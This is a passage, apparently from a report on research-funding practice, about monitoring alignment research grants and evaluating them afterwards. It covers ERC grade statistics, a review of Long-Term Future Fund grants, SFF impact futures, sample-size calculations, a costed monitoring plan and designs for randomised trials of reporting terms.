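The funder should also keep the grades that judges gave before they met. If two judges call a project worthless and the third calls it a breakthrough, a joint grade of "incremental" hides an important disagreement. Such splits are likely in alignment research, where experts have agreed about proposals only slightly more often than they would by chance. Finished work is probably easier to judge than a proposal, but the judges may still disagree about whether it matters.

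The ERC plans to use more AI-based tools in its evaluations under a strategy it revised in 2025. These tools seem well suited to matching papers to grants, but deciding whether a theorem changed a field is much closer to the kinds of judgement that AI models have so far made badly.

### Comparing the result with the forecast

A funder can learn little from a grant's results unless it knows what it expected. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund says that the managers scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. This manager hoped to use the scores to find out whether the fund should look for consensus or back anything that excited at least one manager. To test this, a funder would compare the results of grants that every manager liked with those of grants that had one champion. It would need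 to keep each manager's score as well as the average.

A score of +3 is hard to check after a project ends because it doesn't correspond to an observable result. It is more useful to write down the hoped-for result, its probability and the most likely reason for failure. The table gives an invented record for the two mathematicians studying honest AI systems.

| | Written when the grant began | Found two years after it ended |
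|---|---|---|
| Main result | 10% chance of general conditions that guarantee honesty | Not achieved |
| Smaller result | 30% chance of a proof or counterexample that other teams use | Achieved: two teams dropped an approach because of the pair's counterexample |
| Most likely reason for failure | The pair never find a precise definition of honesty | They found one in month eight, but memory made the problem much harder |
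| Was it a sensible grant? | Yes | Yes, given what the funder knew at the time |

Judges should grade the work before they see the forecast, so that the forecast doesn't influence their grades. Whether the grant was a good bet is a separate question, because most good bets on high-variance projects fail. People who know how a project turned out often find the outcome obvious, so the funder could send the original application to a specialist who doesn't know the result and ask how likely the project was to succeed.

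A review of finished grants covers only the projects the funder chose. Some rejected applicants carry out their projects with other money, and the funder could add a few of those projects to the review. If they did as well as the projects the funder chose, its selection process may be adding very little.

### Are one in five projects really breakthroughs?

The ERC's judges gave each project one of four grades. The table shows the results of the first six rounds and the combined figures for all seven.

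| Grade | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | All seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 21.6% | 24.7% | 19.2% | 15.9% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 20% |
| Major advance | 49.8% | 47.9% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 58% |
| Incremental contribution | 25.1% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 17.6% | 17.7% | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2% |

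The 2020 figures come from the 2021 report, which covers a random sample of 225 from 823 projects that had ended within the same twelve months. The European Research Council takes the weaker grades as a sign that its funding decisions carried some risk, and argues that if none of its risky projects had failed, this would have suggested it was too cautious in choosing them. That argument is fair, but high-variance projects mostly produce little, whereas 78% of the ERC's projects earned one of the top two grades and only 2% achieved nothing appreciable.

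Generous judging could explain part of this. The ERC told its judges to reserve the top grade for "revolutionary work" that created a new paradigm, quickly changed an accepted one, or produced findings or tools that "swept through a field". It funded about 900 projects in 2013. At a rate of 20%, about 180 of those would have produced revolutionary work, which is hard to believe for one funder in one year.

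A modest number of mistakes would be enough to produce such a rate. Suppose that 5% of projects are real breakthroughs, and the judges recognise 90% of them but also give the top grade to 16% of the rest. They would then call

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 20%

of projects breakthroughs, and fewer than a quarter of those would deserve it.

The size of the grants could also explain why so few projects failed. A team with five years of funding can try several things, and the judges graded what it achieved, whether or not that was its original aim. If a team makes five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of a major advance, it has an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Someone with a one-year alignment grant may have time for only one attempt. An alignment funder that aimed for 78% would have to avoid most speculative work.

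The ERC's evidence on risk is weaker than it looks. Its judges classed about 65% of all projects, and 83% of the breakthroughs, as high-risk/high-gain. If 20% of all projects were breakthroughs, then about 26% of the high-risk/high-gain projects were breakthroughs, compared with 10% of the others. In the 2020 round, 88% of the high-risk/high-gain projects earned one of the top two grades, compared with 81.4% of all projects. The ERC concludes that funding such research does not lower performance.

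But if these projects were really riskier, they should have failed more often, not less. The likely reason is that the judges already knew how each project had turned out when they rated its risk. The question also combined risk with potential gain, so a project that never promised much would be left out of the category however risky it was. A fairer test would use ratings from before the work began. The ERC's selection panels assessed proposals on this criterion until 2024.

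The ERC also found that its breakthrough rate stayed roughly constant while the number of projects it funded each year tripled. It infers that a larger budget would buy proportionally more breakthroughs. This may be right, since the ERC says it leaves many excellent proposals unfunded. But the rate would also stay constant if judges graded projects against each other and gave the top grade to the best two of the nine in front of them. The ERC also chose the judges and has an interest in the result. Its president used her introduction to the report to argue for more research funding.

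Generous judging and fairly safe projects probably both contributed to the high rates, but separating their effects requires a comparison group. A funder could create one by mixing in finished projects that it did not fund and hiding from the judges who paid for each. If the judges also call 20% of the unfunded projects breakthroughs, the grade mostly reflects how generous the judges are.

### Sempere's review of speculative grants

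The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were much more like speculative alignment research. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 of them from two funding rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere worked from outside the fund, mostly alone, and searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums. He left out five other grants because of a possible conflict of interest.

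| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 met or beat expectations, six did not, and six left too little information to judge. The overall success rate is therefore very uncertain. It would be 48% if all six unjudged grants failed and 74% if they all succeeded. The six unjudged grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the other 17.

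Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public output as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of these grants, he learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. If, for example, 60% of successful grants and 30% of failed ones lead to public output, then finding none lowers a grant's chance of success from 50% only to 36%. The reviewer learns even less from finding nothing if successful researchers mostly keep their results private, as those at MIRI did.

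Sempere avoided contacting most grantees because it would have made a quick review much more work. A funder has less reason to avoid this, since it already has their email addresses and final reports. Spending an hour on each of the six grants with little available information might have resolved most of the uncertainty.

Sempere also had to work out what the fund had expected, because he found some of its published reasons for the grants opaque. For instance, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly. Nobody had measured those effects. A retrospective reviewer can be drawn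 to results that are easy to measure just as easily as a funder checking on a current project.

Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. This pattern is worth investigating, but only 23 grants are a weak basis for a rule. Sempere also noted that if funders pay only people with a track record, newcomers have to start out working unpaid.

He put the fund's overall success rate at 30 to 40%. This disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate alone isn't enough to judge that, because it doesn't measure how valuable the successes were.

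### What to publish

Sempere wrote a verdict on each grant and showed the verdicts to some of the fund's managers, at least some of whom found them somewhat useful. He published almost none of them. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a bad public review could hurt them or make other people treat them poorly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could disproportionately harm the grantee.

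Sempere (2021) explains in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community* that he considered five options ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement around the fund). He could publish every verdict, or he could publish a summary of the totals, either alone or with all but the most embarrassing verdicts, only the positive ones, or two examples. He chose two examples as the least risky: Miles, who was a fairly public figure, and a community organiser in Moscow who gave permission.

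Publishing only the good verdicts would have exposed the rest, because the fund's list of grants was public. If Sempere had named the 11 grants that met or beat expectations, readers could have identified the other 12 and seen from his table that half of those had disappointed. The ERC can safely name its breakthroughs because it reviews hundreds of projects and leaves most of its grants out of the sample.

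One reader who replied to *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community* suggested that public evaluations would most discourage applicants to speculative funds, because uninformed outsiders can easily mistake a failed project for wasted money. The same reader warned that too much concern about poor evaluations might stop people from writing any.

A small funder could publish its totals, its method and the common reasons for failure, and name individual projects only with permission. Grantees should see a draft of the verdict on their project and be able to correct it, even if it will stay private. They may know about results the reviewers missed, and a mistaken verdict can still prevent them from getting their next grant.

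### Impact futures

A funder can also use later judgements to decide which of its grantmakers to trust with more money. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly to the donor Jaan Tallinn, does this. The fund gives about 40 "speculators" a combined budget of around $20 million for quick grants, though they never receive the money themselves. When a speculator recommends a grant, the fund subtracts it from that person's budget and records an "impact future". A panel of evaluators values the grant in the fund's next main round, and the fund adds money to the speculator's budget according to that value.

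The panel's values are relative to the best use of money in the round. The most valuable dollar of the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as $1 or less. Let *v* be the total value of one speculator's grant on this scale, let *T* be the sum of *v* over all speculation grants, and let *S* be the amount that Tallinn sets aside to refill budgets. The fund adds

*v* × *S* / *T*

to the speculator's budget.

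In the fund's own example, a speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000. The panel values it at $33,000, and Tallinn chooses an *S* three times as large as *T*. Alice gets back $33,000 × 3 = $99,000, so her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With the same multiplier, Alice would break even if the panel valued the grant at about $16,700, a third of its cost. The multiplier also depends on the other speculators. If they found better projects and *T* rose by 20% while *S* stayed the same, the multiplier would fall from 3 to 2.5, and she would get back $82,500.

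Impact futures give grantmakers a reason to care about quality without paying them. But they reward promise more than results, because the grants are valued so soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let speculators make grants for its 2026 main round until 6 May and expected to announce that round's recommendations in September. Few alignment projects will have produced a result in four months. The panel values speculation grants in much the same way as it decides on new grants, so the scheme mainly tests whether speculators and the panel like the same applications.

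Alice should therefore learn to predict the panel's valuations if she wants her budget to grow. Suppose she can give $50,000 to either an odd project she thinks is excellent or a conventional one she thinks is only good. She expects the panel to value the odd one at 20 cents per dollar and the conventional one at 70 cents. If the multiplier is 3, the odd project will cut her budget by $20,000, while the conventional one will raise it by $55,000. The fund openly says that speculators grow their budgets by choosing grants that the next round will value highly. It also says that they may fund projects the panel is unlikely to value, but that their budgets will shrink if they do so often.

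The panel's members change every round, so a speculator who has backed a project would want to know who will judge it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how much that could matter. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups that could all assess the same applications. One group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while another recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, the first of these groups recommended $1,423,000 and the second $77,000. Conflicts of interest, or one group leaving a grant to another, may explain some of the difference.

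Panels also have little time, since the fund requires them only to skim each application. Over 95% of the applications that panels evaluated in past rounds already had a speculation grant, so panels rarely see what speculators turned down, and a speculator loses nothing by rejecting a brilliant project.

Panels sometimes disagree with speculators. In the 2025 round, seven recipients had received speculation grants that exceeded the panel's later recommendations by a total of $590,000. One of them, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, had received $235,000, but the panel recommended $85,000. The total apparently leaves out any organisation that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation, so it may understate the disagreement.

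Waiting for real results would fix the bias towards promise but make the scheme much noisier. Suppose a speculator makes eight grants, each with a 10% chance of an important success. The chance that all eight fail is 43% (0.9<sup>8</sup>), compared with 66% for a less skilled speculator whose grants each have a 5% chance of success. A few years of results would therefore do little to tell them apart. The fund could compromise by refilling half of a speculator's budget after the next round and the other half three years later, once a different panel has seen what the grant achieved. Speculators would then lose less by backing a project that looked odd at first.

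### Paying researchers afterwards

Retroactive funding pays researchers for good work after it is finished. The funder doesn't have to guess which projects will succeed, but somebody else has to cover the costs until then. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be at least $1 million for the team to break even on average, and the team will still get nothing nine times out of ten.

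Impact markets are meant to solve this by letting early backers pay for the work in return for a share of any later prize. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* describes one for projects that had not received a direct grant. Someone who put $100 into a project that later won a prize of twice its original valuation would have $200, which they could give to charity but not withdraw. A backer of 40 independent projects like the one above would have only a 1.5% chance of seeing them all fail (0.9<sup>40</sup>), so backers can bear the risk more easily than a single team can.

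Manifund, the grantmaking platform behind this market, has had little success with impact markets so far. *What happened to impact markets*, an account by one of the people who built the platform, says that small trials were not worth the complication, because good evaluators are scarce and coordinating everyone takes a lot of work. When the author proposed a conference session on impact markets, nobody signed up. The author still considers them the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale, and plans to demonstrate them with imaginary money. For now, an alignment funder has little reason to rely on them. Researchers would also have to guess what the eventual judges will reward, and may play it safe by choosing work whose value is easy to show.

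### How many grants a comparison needs

Many funders would like retrospective evaluation to tell them which method of monitoring works best. For example, a funder might use light reporting for half of its grants and milestones for the other half, then compare the success rates. The number of grants it needs in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

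where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 gives the funder a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the rates are 10% and 15%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

grants in each group, or about 1,360 in total.

| Success rate in one group | Success rate in the other | Grants needed in each group |
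|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |

Raising the success rate from 10% to 15% would be a huge achievement, producing 50% more successes for the same money, but hardly any alignment funder could detect it. If the Long-Term Future Fund had split all of its roughly 820 grants evenly between two methods with these success rates, it would have had only about a 58% chance of detecting the difference.

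Those figures hold only if judges never make mistakes. If judges instead recognise 80% of successes and wrongly count 10% of failures as successes, true rates of 10% and 15% would appear as 17% and 20.5%. The funder would then need about 1,950 grants in each group. More accurate judging can therefore help more than a larger sample.

Even the European Research Council's samples are too small for some comparisons. In the 2020 round, 17.7% of grants to scientists earlier in their careers led to breakthroughs, compared with 18.4% of grants to established scientists. Confirming a gap that small would take about 47,000 grants of each kind. When the council combined all seven rounds, it found a small but statistically significant advantage for established scientists.

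A funder with thirty finished grants has too small a sample to expect to rank its monitoring methods by success rate, and should doubt anyone who claims to have done so with that few. Several funders could pool their results, but only if they agree in advance on what counts as a success and assign grants to each method at random. Without random assignment, the more promising teams may get lighter reporting, and the comparison will then mostly show which teams were better.

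Small samples are more useful for finding out why projects fail. The ERC asked its judges to choose reasons for each weak result. Apart from general underperformance, they most often chose overambition, such as too many objectives or too little time. They also found researchers with the opposite problem, who were satisfied with partial results and never attempted their hardest objectives. The judges recommended testing the critical hypothesis early, which would suit most alignment projects. They also wanted more contingency plans, but funders of speculative research should ask for these cautiously, because a team with a comfortable fallback may turn to it too soon.

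Some patterns are clear enough to act on without a statistical test. If eight of a funder's twelve disappointing grants lost their first six months because the team couldn't hire anyone, the funder can start the next grant's term on the day the first researcher starts work.

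## Writing a monitoring plan and checking it for distortion

Different projects need different monitoring, and the funder should settle the terms before any team signs. Suppose a funder has £10 million and makes 20 two-year grants of £500,000, each paying for two researchers. These grants are close in size to Alignment Project awards, which would average £450,000 if AISI divided its £27 million among 60 projects. Eight grants go to theory, eight to experiments on models and four to tools.

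### What each kind of project needs

The funder starts by writing down its guesses about each kind of project. The figures here are invented.

| | Theory | Experiments | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Value of a success | £25 million | £3.75 million | £1 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| Eventual successes that would meet a target at month 12 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
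| Eventual failures that would meet it | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of success after a miss | 2.1% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Chance below which the funder should stop | 0.75% | 5% | 19% |

At month 12 each project has £250,000 left to spend. If the funder stops a project, the team gets three months' pay, or £62,500, so stopping saves £187,500. The last row is that saving divided by the value of a success.

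A theory project that misses its target still has a 2.1% chance of a £25 million result, which is worth about £515,000 on average. The funder should continue whether or not the project meets its target, so it sets no go/no-go milestone for theory. The £25 million is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Stopping after a miss would make sense only if a success were worth less than about £9.1 million, and at that value a 5% chance of success would not have justified the original £500,000 grant.

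Theory teams therefore send two letters a year and have a two-hour call with an adviser each month. Over two years, the calls take six days of the adviser's time and six of the team's, at a total cost of about £6,800. If the calls raise the chance of success from 5% to just 5.05%, they are worth £12,500. The adviser makes suggestions but has no say over funding.

Experimental teams send the same letters, along with a dated prediction before each main experiment. They also have one go/no-go milestone, which requires an outside researcher to have reproduced an effect that the project depends on by month 12. Nearly every project that will succeed should pass, though many that will fail can pass too. The check gains about £37,000 per project.

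Tool builders also send short milestone notes between letters, because they can usually predict what they will finish. To pass their go/no-go milestone, they need a version that two people outside the team have used on a problem of their own. This check gains about £28,000 per project.

On these guesses, the funder would stop about four of the 12 projects with a go/no-go milestone. That would free £750,000, enough to give six months' closing pay to six of the teams that finish their grants without a renewal. If the funder also gave six months' pay to the teams it stopped at month 12, the gain from each check would fall to about £15,000 for experiments and £9,000 for tools. Distortion would remove the gain altogether if it lowered the chance of success from 15% to 13.9% for experiments, or from 60% to 56.6% for tools.

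### The calendar

| When | What the team provides | Who reads it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | A page on what it cannot yet define, explain or build | The specialist who will answer its letters | Corrections to the plan |
| Every month (theory) | A call about the work | The adviser only | Advice |
| Before each main experiment | A dated prediction | Nobody until month 12 | Nothing |
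| Months 3, 9, 15 and 21 (tools) | Half a page on milestones | The grantmaker | New milestones |
| Month 6 | A letter | The specialist | A reply within three weeks |
| Month 12 | A letter and, except for theory, evidence for the go/no-go milestone | The specialist reads the letter, and an outside checker tests the evidence | The project continues, or closes with three months' pay |
| Months 12 and 24 | Accounts | A finance officer | The funder holds the next payment if they don't arrive |
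| Month 18 | A letter and working notes | One specialist judges the work, another the question | The funder renews, redirects or closes the project |
| Month 24 | A final letter, code and a list of results | The specialist and the grantmaker | A closing note, and closing pay if the funder has not renewed |
| Month 48 | An updated list of results | Three judges who had no part in choosing the project | Changes to future grants |

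At signing, the funder also writes its own forecast, which the judges open at month 48, after grading the work. The funder gives the team a separate page on what will count at month 18.

A funder should delete any document in the calendar that lacks a reader or a use, because requests for information tend to pile up. *The post-award effort of managing and reporting on funded research* found 22 kinds of information that funders may ask for in progress reports. Of the 14 groups of reporting purposes it identified, its sources mentioned assessing impact most often, and monitoring a project's progress ranked eighth.

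### What the monitoring costs

Two researchers work a combined total of about 880 days over two years, so each day costs the grant about £570. A letter that takes a day to write, sent twice a year, uses four days per project. A monthly report that takes a day and a half uses 36 days, or about 4% of the team's time.

Official estimates suggest that a day is a realistic time for writing a letter. In the Federal Register (2024), NIH estimated eight hours for the core of an annual progress report and ten for the final one, plus two hours for a section on sharing data. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives an average of 6.6 hours per report. At that rate, 24 monthly reports would take about 20 days instead of 36. Large centres need far longer, and NSF (2024) allowed 150 hours for each engineering research centre's report. These are the agencies' own estimates, and researchers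 may take longer. *The post-award effort of managing and reporting on funded research* cites a 2007 study in which researchers with US federal grants ranked progress reports as their biggest administrative burden, ahead of proposals.

The UK's technology department, DSIT, of which AISI is part, has a standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants it funds. The agreement provides for monthly reports, reviews and instalments, with a space for deliverables beside each instalment. Before paying a claim, the department must be satisfied that the team has delivered the funded activities for that period. This is stricter than AISI's guidance for applicants suggests, and it makes the wording of deliverables important. A team whose proof fails would still have met the deliverable "work on the main lemma", but not "prove the main lemma". By contrast, ARIA's (2024) model grant for individuals has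 quarterly reviews and a reporting frequency set separately for each project.

The table compares five plans for the whole portfolio, assuming that every project runs its full term. The funder spends a quarter of a day on each letter or milestone note, half a day on each monthly or quarterly report, and three days on each go/no-go milestone, including the outside checker's time. Each monthly or quarterly report takes a team a day and a half. In the mixed plan, experimental teams spend two days on predictions, tool builders spend two days on milestone notes, and both spend two more days preparing for the go/no-go check.

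| Plan | Teams' days | Funder's and advisers' days | Cost at £570 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters a year for everyone | 80 | 20 | £57,000 |
| The mixed plan | 176 | 108 | £162,000 |
| Quarterly reports for everyone | 240 | 80 | £182,000 |
| The mixed plan, with monthly reports for tools instead | 288 | 136 | £242,000 |
| Monthly reports for everyone | 720 | 240 | £547,000 |

Under any of these plans, the funder also needs about eight days per project for its forecast, the renewal decision and the retrospective evaluation. That adds 160 days, or £91,000.

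Monthly reports for everyone cost £385,000 more than the mixed plan, and that difference would cover over three-quarters of another grant. They also take 240 days of staff time, more than one person's working year. The 12 go/no-go checks are much better value because they take 60 days, or £34,000, and gain about £410,000 if they cause no distortion.

For theory, however, the time that monthly reports take is a weaker argument against them than the harm they could do to the research. Switching a theory team from the mixed plan to monthly reports costs about £18,000 in extra time. If the switch also lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4.9%, it costs another £25,000. If it instead raises the chance to 5.1%, the £25,000 gain more than covers the extra time. The funder therefore needs to know how the reports change the research, which timesheets don't show.

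### Signs of distortion

Five patterns suggest that teams are working for the monitoring. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A check that can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A team meets every milestone | The work went well, or was easier than anyone expected | Show the original milestones to a specialist who doesn't know the results, and ask how likely a good team was to meet them all |
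| The plan never changes | It was a good plan, as is common for tools | Ask what the team worked on last week, and compare that with the plan |
| The letters contain no negative results | The team has been lucky, or is still building its equipment | Count the dated predictions whose results never appear in a letter |
| Output arrives just before the funder's deadlines | Conference deadlines fall at the same time, or the team writes everything up at once | Move the date for half the teams and see whether their output moves with it |
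| Colleagues hear a different story | Colleagues want technical detail, or some results are confidential | Ask the team to name its biggest unsolved problem in a talk to colleagues, and see whether the last letter mentions it |

The funder can judge the first sign better across the portfolio than in one project. The funder guesses that about 65% of experimental projects will meet their month-12 target, so the chance that all eight do is about 3% (0.65<sup>8</sup>). If all eight do, the projects may be better than the funder thought, but the target may also have been too easy, or the teams may have neglected harder work to meet it. Clean records were also rare at ARPA-E, where nearly every project fell behind its plan at some point.

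A funder can more easily tell whether failures are missing from the letters when the team has made predictions. If a team gives each of eight independent experiments a 60% chance of working, it should expect all eight to work less than 2% of the time. A perfect record then suggests that the team either underestimated its chances or left failures out of the letters. The dated notes will usually show which explanation is right.

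Output that clusters before deadlines may be harmless if the team is only delaying the write-up of finished work, which the funder can check from the dates on the team's code and data. It is more worrying if the team abandons a difficult problem for six weeks before each deadline to produce something presentable. The researchers' calendars would help tell the two cases apart, but the funder should look at them only if the team agrees, since an inspection could make people more guarded.

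The last sign is the hardest to check fairly. If a funder questions a team's colleagues without the team's knowledge, everyone will soon give it the same guarded answers. It is better to ask for a talk that the team was already going to give. It is also better not to involve the adviser in the check, because theory teams will stop being candid with an adviser who gathers evidence.

A single sign is weak evidence, because if each of the five appears independently in 20% of healthy projects, about two-thirds of healthy projects will show at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%). The funder should look into any project that shows three signs, and any sign that is common among teams on one set of terms but rare among teams on other terms.

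If a check finds distortion, the funder should change its terms before it blames the team. A team that hides failed experiments may have seen the last team that reported one suffer for it. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E reacted mainly to trouble, and a funder that does this gives teams a good reason to avoid looking weak. The funder could drop the milestone, move the decision to a later date, or publicly renew the funding of a team that reported a failure well.

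### What funders have tested so far

These checks can suggest that a rule is causing harm, but an experiment would give better evidence. Funders have recently begun to experiment with their own methods, mostly with how they choose projects. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding works, started a programme to help them in 2024 that runs until the end of 2027. RoRI's *AFIRE* lists four subjects: applicants reviewing each other's proposals, lotteries among good proposals, AI systems that match proposals to reviewers, and rejection by staff without outside review.

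The UK Metascience Unit is a government team that studies science funding. Its report *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that having applicants review each other's applications cut the time to reach a decision by about three months, and that there was too little evidence to call lotteries highly effective. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* gives the unit's budget as £49 million for 2026 to 2030. The unit's work includes large randomised trials, and its themes for 2026 to 2028 are research assessment, how AI is changing science, and better measures of research quality.

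No funder seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned reporting terms, such as whether a grantee sends quarterly reports. Such a trial would be feasible, because some funders already use a lottery for the more important decision of who gets a grant. RoRI's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)* describes how the British Academy checks whether applications are good enough and then draws lots among those that are. More than 2,000 applications have gone into the draw.

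The Good Science Project has urged funders to manage some projects closely and leave others alone. A comparison of the two groups will be fair only if the funder assigns projects to them at random.

### How to test reporting terms

The funder could divide its eight theory teams at random, with four sending two letters a year and four reporting against milestones every quarter. It would divide its experiment teams and its tool teams separately in the same way. Both groups would get the same money, advice and renewal rules, so that only the reporting differed.

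*Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) sets three conditions for such an experiment. The design must allow conclusions about cause and effect, the funder must declare its main outcome and analysis in advance, and the funder must commit to sharing the results whatever they are. The funder should also tell teams about the experiment before they accept their grants.

It needs to measure the same things in the same way for both groups:

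- For changes of direction, each team writes a page on its question at the start and another at the end. A specialist who doesn't know the team's reporting terms compares them. The funder shouldn't count changes in the reports themselves, because a team that reports more often will record more changes even if its work is no different.
- For time spent, researchers fill in a ten-minute diary in four randomly chosen weeks a year.
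- For quality, experts rate each team's results without knowing its reporting terms. Someone else first removes milestones and dates from the material.

With a portfolio of 20 grants, a funder can measure only some of these. It would be easy to detect a difference between four days of reporting and 36. If teams on letters changed direction twice on average and teams on milestones only once, the funder would need about 24 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so two or three funders would have to work together. Detecting a difference in success rates would take hundreds of grants.

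Expert ratings fall in between, and their reliability depends on the number of raters. The UK Metascience Unit found that agreement among reviewers of grant proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If ratings of finished alignment work were equally reliable, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in true quality would take about 90 projects in each group with nine raters, or 157 with three. Alignment experts may well agree less, in which case both numbers would be higher. Few funders have 180 projects, but several could combine their data if they used the same measures. Stafford (2025) describes work on a standard set of outcomes for funders' experiments. The candidates include project quality and how innovative or conservative projects are, and both would suit a trial of reporting terms.

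This design can't show whether strict reporting makes people propose less ambitious projects, because the teams have already chosen theirs. To test that, a funder could randomly choose which potential applicants hear about each set of reporting terms, then have experts rate the ambition of the proposals without knowing which terms the applicants saw.

A survey would be a cheaper start. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) describes a survey on hypothetical grants, which found that larger grants and longer grants each made people focus less on speed. A funder could vary the reporting terms instead of the size and length, and ask researchers which of several projects they would propose. People may not do what they say, but the answers could show which terms are worth testing with real grants.

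The funder can also test its go/no-go decisions without stopping any projects. RoRI is setting up a "shadow experiment" on rejection by staff, and Stafford names UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, as the leading participant. Staff predict which proposals have the least chance of success, while the normal review goes ahead unchanged. The funder in the example could do this with its eight theory grants, since it doesn't plan to stop any of them at month 12. A grantmaker would privately write down which projects they would have stopped and leave the list with someone outside the funder. At month 48 the judges would grade all eight projects before anyone opened the list. Eight projects are too few to show how good the grantmaker's judgement is, but if a project on the list was the portfolio's only success, the funder would have a strong reason to doubt its stopping rules.
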